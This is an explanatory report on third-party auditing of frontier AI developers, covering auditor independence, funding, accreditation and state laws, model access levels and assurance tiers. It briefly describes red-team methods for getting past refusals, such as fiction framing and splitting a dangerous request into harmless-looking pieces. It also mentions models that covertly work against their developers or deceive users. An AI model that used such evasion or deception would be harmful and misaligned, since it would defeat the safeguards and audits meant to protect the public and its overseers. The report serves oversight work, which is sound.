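# Third-party auditing of AI systems under regulation: who can audit, what authorities check, and why US executive orders left mandatory audits out

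## What is a third-party audit of an AI system?

A third-party audit of an AI system is a check of a developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria, by a body independent of the developer and its customers. The idea comes from older fields, where accounting firms audit the books of public companies and independent laboratories test consumer products. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) concluded that rigorous audits of the companies building the most capable models did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although a few outside reviews came close. In December 2026 the White House said that six AI and chip companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

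### Who counts as a third party

The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines three kinds of check by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. A first-party check is one that a provider makes of its own product or organisation, even if it hires a consultant who acts for it and under its control. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the result, such as a bank that tests a chatbot before buying a licence. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) gives a public-sector example, in which a government body may need an assessment of an AI product's bias before buying it. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result.

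Writers on AI disagree about how to classify an auditor whom the developer pays. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor hired by the company "external" and reserves "third party" for bodies that the company did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes paid contractors, including the big accounting firms, as second parties. The auditors that the six companies are about to hire would not be third parties as either paper uses the term, but they would be under the ISO/IEC usage, provided that the companies do not control their work.

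The wider usage fits financial auditing, where the accounting firm counts as a third party even though the audited company pays it. But it leaves open how independent a given auditor is. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights non-profit, offers a more practical test, which is to ask who controls which systems the auditor may examine, which questions it may ask, and how much of the result it may disclose.

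Regulators don't fit neatly into the first-, second- and third-party categories. ISO/IEC class them as second parties because they represent consumers and the public. *Audit*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), uses an older ISO definition that classes government agencies as third parties. The label matters little. A public authority has legal powers that a private auditor lacks, so "government inspection" is a clearer name for what it does.

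### The parts of an audit, and its neighbours

An audit has four parts: the party audited, the criteria, the evidence and the published conclusion.

ISO/IEC define an audit as a process of obtaining information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object meets specified requirements. These requirements must be set in advance, or the auditor would not know what information to collect. For an AI developer, the criteria might be a statute, a technical standard, the company's own safety policy or a single public claim. Claims alone are weak criteria, since a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" will always pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply outside standards as well. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, similarly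 recommends that an audit should at least be able to test claims about a system's fitness for purpose, performance, processes and controls, and should apply substantive criteria whatever the company has claimed.

Evidence can include test results, logs, internal documents and interviews with staff. The assurance level grades how much confidence the conclusion deserves, based on how much of this evidence the auditor could see and verify. The conclusion should state what the auditor covered, the reasoning, and how long the finding holds. Brundage and colleagues accept that the public may get a redacted version while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, reads the full one. An audit that only the company's engineers see may well improve the product, but outsiders can't act on it. *AI auditing* (2024) makes accountability part of the definition for roughly this reason, requiring the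 assessment to play some role in consequential judgements about the technology.

People often use "audit" interchangeably with several related terms, which causes problems when a law requires one of these things and a company supplies another.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses the term for the assessment that auditors run on the model during an audit, so an evaluation can be one source of evidence among others. Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which testers act as attackers and try to get harmful output from the system. Bogen points out that red-teaming can aim to find unforeseen harms, which takes a broad mix of testers who are free to explore, or to measure whether a particular safeguard works, which takes specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol.

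Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. It includes testing, inspection and certification, and it need not involve an outsider. Under EU product rules, the maker may do it alone in some cases, and in others needs a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the job. Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets the requirements. When the maker issues the statement itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or laboratory is competent.

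### One claim under four checks

Suppose that a developer says its new chatbot refuses at least 99% of requests for help in making biological weapons.

The company's safety team writes 2,000 such requests, and the model refuses every one. If the 2,000 were a fair random sample of what attackers will ask, the true failure rate would very probably be below 0.15% (with no failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of trials). The sample is the weak point because the team chose the requests. The team also decided what counted as a refusal, and it works for a company with a launch date. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Internal testing gives the company some grounds for its claim, but outsiders have to take its word for what those grounds are.

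Next, an outside evaluator gets three weeks of black-box access, so it can send the model inputs and read the outputs but cannot look inside. Its testers write their own requests, presenting some as fiction and splitting others into harmless-looking pieces. If the model helps with far more than one in a hundred, the result casts doubt on the claim. If it refuses them all, the evaluator has shown only that these testers did not find a way past the safeguards of the version they received in the three weeks they had. Customers may be using a different version. The developer may also have influenced the timing and scope of the work and what the evaluator could publish, as Brundage and colleagues say developers commonly can. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations of its models will create meaningful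 oversight.

A third-party auditor first establishes which products the sentence covers and what counts as help. The auditor then reruns a sample of the 2,000 tests to see whether the results match those reported, checks whether the tested model is the one customers use, reads the records of the decision to release it, and interviews the people who made that decision. The auditor also looks for situations where refusals don't prevent harm. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat window may still give harmful help inside a larger program that breaks the task into steps and calls the model for each.

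Auditors might conclude that the claim held for specific products on specific dates and that the company followed its own release rule. Or they might conclude that the 2,000 requests were the easy ones. In an audit of this depth, which takes months, auditors can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results. They would probably miss a sophisticated fraud, because at this level of assurance they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

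A government inspector checks whether the company broke a legal duty, for instance by publishing a false safety claim or leaving out a safeguard required by statute. Depending on the statute, the inspector can compel the company to hand over documents, and the authority can impose a fine or order a change. None of this requires a new test of the model. If no law covers the matter, the inspector has nothing to enforce, even if the chatbot behaves very badly.

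Some government testing is outside evaluation by a public body rather than inspection in this sense. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, by agreement with the developers. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have fixed safety problems as a result.

### Products, models and companies

The chatbot example concerns a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, such as writing code and answering medical questions, and can be built into other firms' software. The auditor therefore has to choose which risks to examine and can give a verdict only on those. A hiring tool is much easier to audit because it has one job and the auditor can state a criterion in advance, for example, that the tool should recommend men and women at similar rates.

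Auditing a whole company means examining how it makes decisions, what it runs internally and how it protects its models, as well as what it sells. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of frontier developers should mainly be done at this level. A favorable audit of the flagship product can mislead if the company uses a riskier version internally, or if thieves can copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and run it without the safeguards. The argument seems right for misuse and theft, but less clearly so for a hiring tool, where the harm occurs in one employer's decisions and an audit of the product in use examines those decisions more directly. Even then, a fully credible audit would depend on someone having checked the underlying model.

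The timing of an audit matters as much as its unit. An audit before release leaves time to delay the launch. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) stresses that if an audit starts only after release, harm can spread while the developer works on a remedy. But the findings of a pre-release audit soon become outdated, because developers keep changing filters, instructions and the tools that a model can use. Brundage and colleagues would match the schedule to the pace of change: a deep review of governance once or twice a year, an extra review after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of day-to-day behaviour. An audit after an incident comes too late for the people already harmed, but the auditors have the advantage of knowing where to look.

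### The case for outside checks, and the main worry

The main argument for audits is that outsiders cannot verify a developer's safety claims from published information alone. Much of what they would need to know about a frontier model is secret, some of it for good reason, since a full account of how the safeguards work would help people defeat them. Someone trusted by both the developer and outsiders therefore has to read the confidential material and report on it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) was early to make this argument, and proposed giving auditors privileged and secured access to private information so they can judge whether developers' claims are accurate.

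The alternative to a third-party audit is for companies to assess themselves. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case where too much self-certification let commercial pressure override safety. They add that one credible audit can serve many customers who could not examine the model themselves. However, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists poor access to information as a barrier for outside auditors, partly because firms fear exposing their commercial secrets.

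The main worry is that a weak audit may leave customers, investors or legislators worse off than no audit if they stop asking questions because a certificate exists. Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments firm, both collapsed in accounting scandals despite having outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues read these cases as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The warning is relevant to frontier AI, where auditors have only a handful of large potential clients. Even honest auditors face an "expectations gap" because the public takes a clean audit as a guarantee that there is no fraud, which auditors don't promise.

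AI audits face an added difficulty because the tests are immature. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even when the tests work, the audit criteria can be wrong. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York City's 2021 law on auditing hiring tools, whose scope is apparently too narrow to change much of what employers do.

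Because of these weaknesses, a legal requirement for an audit achieves little until the law also specifies the criteria, the auditor's access and who is responsible for a careless report. Self-assessment is not a better alternative, because it relies on the same immature tests and has a larger conflict of interest.

Legislators can provide for outside checks in two main ways. A law can require developers to hire private auditors, with the government setting the rules and supervising. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the US advocacy group Transparency Coalition, likens such auditors to financial accounting firms. Or a law can empower a competent authority, the public body that applies and enforces it, to check systems itself. Brazil's AI bill builds on this second approach. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, because most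 governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts and because this arrangement spreads power over AI more widely. However, a public authority does not need the developer's repeat business, and it can have legal powers to compel answers.

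## Who is able to audit a frontier model, and who vouches for the auditors?

Probably no organisation today has every skill needed for a full audit of a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues set the minimum at deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because a team can't audit a job that none of its members knows how to do. Few outside teams could meet that stricter standard. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect a lead auditor to hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole result.

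### Specialist evaluators

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are small research organisations that test frontier models for problems such as dangerous abilities and deception. METR and Transluce are non-profits. Apollo Research focuses on models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and also offers a monitoring product.

They have usually tested models shortly before release. The practice goes back to the launch of GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK government institutes as testers of early versions of its o3 model.

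These jobs can be quite limited. For an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to query the model and read its outputs and reasoning. The assessment relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR took no payment and drafted the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR is open about these terms, and the evaluation is useful, but it falls far short of an audit.

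In the autumn of 2026, some evaluators got much deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use to judge how much AI had sped up the company's own research. Again METR took no money, only free use of Anthropic's models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative about risk, because it said the material could help other developers move faster. An auditor's role is roughly to read confidential evidence on the public's behalf, but with this much redacted, readers must rely mostly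 on METR's reputation.

OpenAI followed in November with places for four "embedded" assessors, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce a fee. It approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

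Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says this arrangement does not provide it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a Reuters finding that Anthropic and OpenAI had both already sought significant control over what evaluators can release, because they worried about trade secrets.

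Unlike the other three, Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models, and its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI directs the work, it would be a first-party check under the ISO/IEC definitions, regardless of its scientific quality.

The specialists' main weakness is that they have no right of access. They depend on an invitation that the developer can let lapse. They are also few, and their expertise is in research. Other professions have more experience with work such as checking whether managers followed the company's release procedure all year.

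### Accounting firms, security assessors and testing laboratories

Accountants and security assessors know how to check whether a company does what it says. They sample records, test controls, interview staff, and sign an opinion that another professional can later review. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, fairly credits technical evaluators with understanding model behaviour and attacks, and assurance professionals with experience of governance, controls and evidence. Desai thinks neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

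The audited company normally pays these firms, whose AI work has grown out of existing products. Desai points to a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, an AI insurance company. It combines a SOC 2 examination (an accountant's report on how a service provider protects its systems and data) with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. This suits a business buying an AI agent, but it would be much less informative about a frontier training run. An accounting firm could correctly confirm that a developer ran all of its planned safety tests without knowing whether the tests were any good.

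Information security has the most mature outside profession. Brundage and colleagues note that it has an established market of penetration testers, who are paid to try to break into systems. They want the lead auditor to see those testers' findings even when the developer hires them separately, so that there is no gap in coverage between ordinary security risks, such as stolen trade secrets, and risks peculiar to AI, such as tampered training data.

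Product-testing laboratories offer repeatable tests against a fixed standard. The usual model is Germany's TÜV, a group of inspection bodies that began with steam boilers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues from this history that countries should create trusted third-party institutions before the first AI disaster. The case for early institutions is good, but the analogy is limited. An inspector can test a boiler against an agreed pressure limit, but frontier AI has no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, so a laboratory would have little to test against. None of OpenAI's four assessors is a laboratory of this kind. Laboratories may be better suited to narrow products such as medical software, or to parts of a frontier audit that have a stable test.

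### Academics and government institutes

Universities have many of the people who could do the technical work. Brundage and colleagues call this talent pool "impossible to ignore" and suggest training professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students to take part in audits for extra income. Most outside researchers currently work with public products and information. Even that carries some risk, because developers' rules against misuse can also prohibit safety research, and testers who try to get dangerous output may lose their accounts or face legal threats. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, experts at a Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop called for legal protections and standardised evaluation practices.

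Researchers funded by academic salaries and grants are more independent of developers than they would be if developers paid them a fee, though some groups also take industry money. Universities cannot easily offer continuity, because much of auditing consists of rechecking the same procedure, which does not earn anyone a doctorate.

Taxpayers fund government institutes such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, so the institutes' income does not depend on a developer's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues think that audits at the highest level of assurance would probably need government involvement, partly because some of the relevant information concerns national security. But the institutes test only by agreement, so developers can refuse them access. Their independence is also limited, because a government that buys a developer's products, or wants its own companies to beat foreign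 rivals, has an interest in the test results.

The institutes do not present themselves as a replacement for private evaluators. Ten of them, counting the EU's, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the network's first joint guidance, completed in July 2026, describes third-party evaluators as "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

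### Tests of independence

Brundage and colleagues borrow most of their conditions from financial auditing. Individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they audit. Audit firms should keep auditing strictly apart from consulting, and no single client should account for too much of their revenue. Staff who move between a developer and an audit firm should wait out a cooling-off period. Financial and advisory ties should appear in a public register.

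Auditors face stricter conditions for audits meant to provide more assurance. For a limited audit of a few weeks, Brundage and colleagues would accept standard disclosures of conflicts. For a months-long audit based on direct evidence, they want accredited auditors, cooling-off periods, revenue from a range of clients and published terms of engagement. For high assurance, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

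The revenue limit is the hardest of these to meet. Other fields typically limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An audit firm that did only frontier audits and charged every client the same would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. Six AI and chip companies have joined the accord with the White House, so a firm that audited all six would still get about 17% of its revenue from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit. They add that a firm could stay below the limit more easily by also serving other AI companies or doing other kinds of work. But if that work includes consulting for frontier developers, it brings back the conflict the limit is meant to prevent.

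The field's own standard, AEF-1, is less demanding. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, published it as a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and payment must not depend on the results. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and keep control of its methods. It should also report who did the work, what the work covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, names METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. The letter goes further than the standard in places; for example, it would rule out evaluators that do other significant business with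 frontier companies.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism of AEF-1, comparing it with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science. AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also objects that the clause on control names only the developer under evaluation, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaching it. Cardiology guideline panels treat ties to a competing manufacturer as relevant and bar panelists who have them from voting on the affected recommendations.

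Bak-Coleman describes real cases of ties between evaluators and AI developers. One of the METR evaluators at Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, although nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

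These cases are weaker evidence of bad faith than they may sound. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own published disclosures, so METR told its readers about a conflict that the checklist did not cover. AEF-1 also has a general clause on disclosing relevant conflicts, which a conscientious evaluator would read to include a pending job offer. But a standard has to work for less conscientious evaluators too, and specific questions matter for them. Adding a look-back period and a question about job offers would be easy. Disclosure can't settle, however, whether the evaluator in the job talks should have stayed on the project.

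### A small pool, with shares

Brundage and colleagues report that many frontier AI experts hold shares in frontier AI companies. These experts would have a conflict of interest if they audited a company whose share price affects their own wealth, but a rule excluding all of them might leave too few people to do the audits.

They compromise by treating the lead auditor more strictly than the rest of the team. The lead should own no direct stake in the audited company and should disclose indirect ones. Other team members may own shares but must disclose them. Someone who recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question instead of leading the audit. A firm could get around this by appointing a lead auditor who has no conflicts but leads in name only, while the subcontractor runs the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors sign their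 findings personally, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

Selling the shares often isn't possible, because many of these companies are still private and a former employee may be unable to sell at short notice. Even someone with an ordinary index fund may own a very small stake in a listed AI company. Brundage and colleagues leave such cases for more detailed rules.

Embedding auditors in a company makes friendships and career hopes more likely, and these are harder to list on a register than shares. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to Friday drinks find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But the same closeness is how auditors learn where to look. Rotating the on-site staff would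 limit the damage, if there are enough qualified people to replace them.

### Who chooses and pays

An auditor has a reason to please a developer that chooses and pays it, even if everyone involved is honest. The developer can narrow the audit's scope before signing the contract, dispute the draft report, and hire another firm next year if it dislikes the final version. The auditor knows this when it judges borderline findings. If it gives the developer the benefit of the doubt on five of them, the report will be wrong even though the auditor never lied.

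AEF-1 bans fees that depend on the result, but as Brundage and colleagues observe, the auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Auditors that refuse payment face similar pressure. METR took no fee from Anthropic, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, but both depend on the developers for future access, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 offers no remedy for this. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. These measures would help an evaluator survive a dispute with a developer but would not restore its access.

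The more ambitious remedies change who chooses the auditor. With pooled fees, every developer pays into a common fund that pays the auditors, so no auditor's income depends on one developer's goodwill. This works only if somebody else also assigns the auditor, because developers who can still choose can steer the fund's money to firms they find agreeable. Researchers have tried combining assignment and central payment for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

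Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that a limited audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one that takes months $1 million or more. Auditing six companies at the deeper level would take a pool of at least about $6 million per round, a small amount for firms of this size. Funding the pool would be easier than deciding who runs it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rest on the developers' own tests or on vendors they select. The clearinghouse would need enough expertise to match auditors to jobs, and it would be an obvious target for lobbying, since whoever controlled it would control every audit.

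Rotation, a milder remedy, requires a developer to change auditors after a fixed term. An auditor that will lose the client anyway has less to gain by pleasing it, and its successor may find problems it let pass. But a new team needs time to learn a company's systems, and in a market with very few auditors, two firms might swap clients and avoid criticizing each other's past work. Rotation should become more useful as the number of auditors grows.

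Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having clients pay their auditors, before the sector grew much further. The companies in the accord are due to hire their own auditors that December.

### An auditor of auditors

The accord does not specify who may carry out the audits. Desai calls this a critical gap, because it leaves open what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

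Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the accounting firms that audit listed US companies. Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron and other accounting scandals. The AI version would be a private non-profit whose standards need government approval. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and, in serious cases, revoke their accreditation. A private body could pay more than the civil service, which matters because the auditors it oversees could earn much more in the industry.

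Inspection would be the oversight body's most valuable function. The body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. If the two reached different conclusions from the same evidence, the body would learn something about the auditors or about how immature the methods are. Without such checks, accreditation mostly shows that an auditor met the entry requirements.

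Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation. A basic credential would cover AI systems, audit method and ethics, with endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could qualify through their credentialed staff and quality management. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would give newcomers a way to enter the field.

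An oversight body can fall under the influence of those it oversees. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues want the body to have diverse funding and to draw a significant share of its board from outside the AI and audit industries. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls the board.

The risk of legal liability may also lead auditors, reasonably, to refuse the riskiest systems, which most need an audit. A developer might sue over a good-faith report that lowered its share price, and most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues favour a narrow legal "safe harbour" for auditors who follow accepted practice. A broader one could let a careless auditor and a careless developer both escape responsibility for the same harm.

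A full PCAOB-style body needs legislation, which takes time. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, until then, companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public reviews of auditors' work. In Europe, notified bodies already check some regulated products. The EU's AI Office has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators for the riskiest general-purpose models. It published the results as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

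### Standards and a registry in California, a study in Virginia

American states have begun to build parts of this system. The three laws below date from 2026 and are summarised by the Transparency Coalition, whose staff testified for the California measures. The laws use "independent verification organisation" (IVO) to mean roughly what "auditor" means here.

California split the oversight of auditors between two laws. SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups of interested parties to set standards and procedures for IVOs. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 instead directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of IVOs by an existing or new state agency and to recommend legislation. The Transparency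 Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Customers can use a register to see which auditors are in business, and the state can remove auditors from it after misconduct. Being listed is evidence of competence only if somebody tests auditors before adding them. Accreditation provides that test, and licensing makes passing it a condition of doing the work. AB 1405 already bars unregistered auditors from doing the work, as licensing laws usually do, but the standards that would make registration meaningful depend on the SB 813 working groups, so for now the registry is mainly a foundation for later rules.

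The timing also matters outside California, because Illinois's SB 315 already requires frontier developers to have annual third-party audits. If developers need auditors before anyone has agreed on what makes an auditor competent, they will hire whoever is available, and those early contracts may establish practices that later standards have to replace.

### Would licensing entrench incumbents or freeze methods?

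One objection to licensing is that it protects the first firms to get licensed. Large accounting and assessment firms have compliance departments to handle applications, insurance and record-keeping, but a group of five researchers with a better way to detect deception in models may not. If the rules also define "audit" broadly, unregistered academics who publish a critical test of a chatbot could appear to be practicing without a license. Having fewer auditors would also raise prices and make it easier for developers to form close relationships with all of them.

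The proposals partly address this. Tiered credentials and limited roles for unaccredited specialists would let a small group contribute to an audit without meeting every requirement for a full auditor, and an oversight board drawn largely from outside the audit industry would have less reason to keep competitors out. Lawmakers can also define an audit to cover paid opinions that others rely on, but not ordinary research. Whether California's rules will work this way depends on details that the working groups and the agency still have to settle.

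The worry that licensing would freeze audit methods seems harder to answer. Traditional standards take years to revise, while AI capabilities can change within months. A licence that required particular tests would soon leave auditors running obsolete ones, and developers would train their models to pass them. Brundage and colleagues respond that the rules should set lasting goals and let practices change, as financial audit standards do in part. They also concede that if the rules leave too much open, developers can shop around for an auditor who will give them a favourable opinion.

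It would be sensible to legislate first on auditors' financial ties and honesty, with limits on shareholdings, cooling-off periods, disclosure of who chose and paid the auditor, and a duty to report denied access. These rules address better-understood problems and do not depend on this year's models. Test methods are still immature and will change with the models, so they could be left to a standards body, which can revise them without new legislation. This approach would not guarantee competent audits.

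Many of the people making the case for accreditation would profit from it. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article states, so a rule requiring accredited auditors would bring it customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could win audit work. Leaders of several evaluation groups also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. Their arguments may still be right, and people who do the work are likely to know what good work requires. But legislators should look hardest at the provisions that restrict who may compete, and should hear from academics and small evaluators before adopting them. There is less reason to suspect self-interest in proposals that would burden auditors, such as public inspection of their work and an end to clients choosing their own auditors.

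## What must an auditor examine, and how much access does that take?

Even a competent, independent auditor can judge only what the developer lets it see. Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, such as in cyberattacks; unintended harm by a model, such as permanently deleting important files; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harm from the way people and AI systems interact, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills through reliance on AI, because these are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

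To judge those risks, an auditor would have to examine at least:

- The behaviour of the models and of the products built around them, including the filters, the standing instructions that the company gives a model, and the tools that the model can use.
- The security of the weights: who can copy them, where the company stores them, and what would stop an outside attacker or a dishonest employee.
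- Internal use. A company may run unreleased models for its own research, sometimes with wider permissions than any customer gets.
- Computing hardware. Records of what the company's chips were doing can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned to the auditor.
- Governance records, such as release checklists, risk assessments, incident reports and meeting notes.
- Staff, through interviews. A checklist shows what people signed, but not whether anyone felt free to refuse.

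Interviews also help auditors work out where to look. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". This is an exaggeration, because auditors can search a million documents with software, but they still need someone to explain which ones matter.

### Why testing the model is not enough

Auditors who approve a company's flagship product may know nothing of a riskier version that it runs internally. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when auditors treat a correct finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. This mistake is easy to make with frontier developers because each runs many systems at once. Besides the flagship product, there may be cheaper models, versions adapted for particular customers, and copies in a customer's own data centre. Even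 a single model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another, since engineers can loosen a filter or connect a new tool without changing the weights.

The error can also make a company look worse than it is. A model that tends to deceive its users may pose little risk under strict controls, so an alarming test result alone doesn't show that the risk is high.

Model tests reveal least about security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its training systems or stored weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. An auditor could not have detected that risk through refusal tests, however many they ran.

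### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, and the last layer scores every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The lists in between are the model's activations. Engineers call the layers that produce them "hidden" because users never see their contents.

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does, though ideally with a far higher query limit. Grey-box access adds some of what happens in between, such as the scores for possible next words or the activations of a few layers. With white-box access, the auditor can see all the activations and the weights, and may also be able to retrain the model. Retraining can remove the model's tendency to refuse requests, which lets the auditor find out what the model could do for someone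 who got past the safeguards. A developer can achieve much the same by giving the auditor a "helpful-only" version that lacks this tendency.

People use these labels inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues include next-word scores in the black-box access they recommend for the most basic audits, whereas *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats them as a step beyond it. A contract that lists each item the auditor will receive is therefore safer than one that promises "grey-box access". The labels also cover only the model, so a law could give auditors full white-box access but no right to ask anyone why the company released it.

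### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A high level means that the audit's conclusions are reliable, not that the company is safe, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they take on trust | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
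| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most company statements, including those about training | Feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; sample logs; computing records; safety documents; interviews across several teams | That the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
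| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
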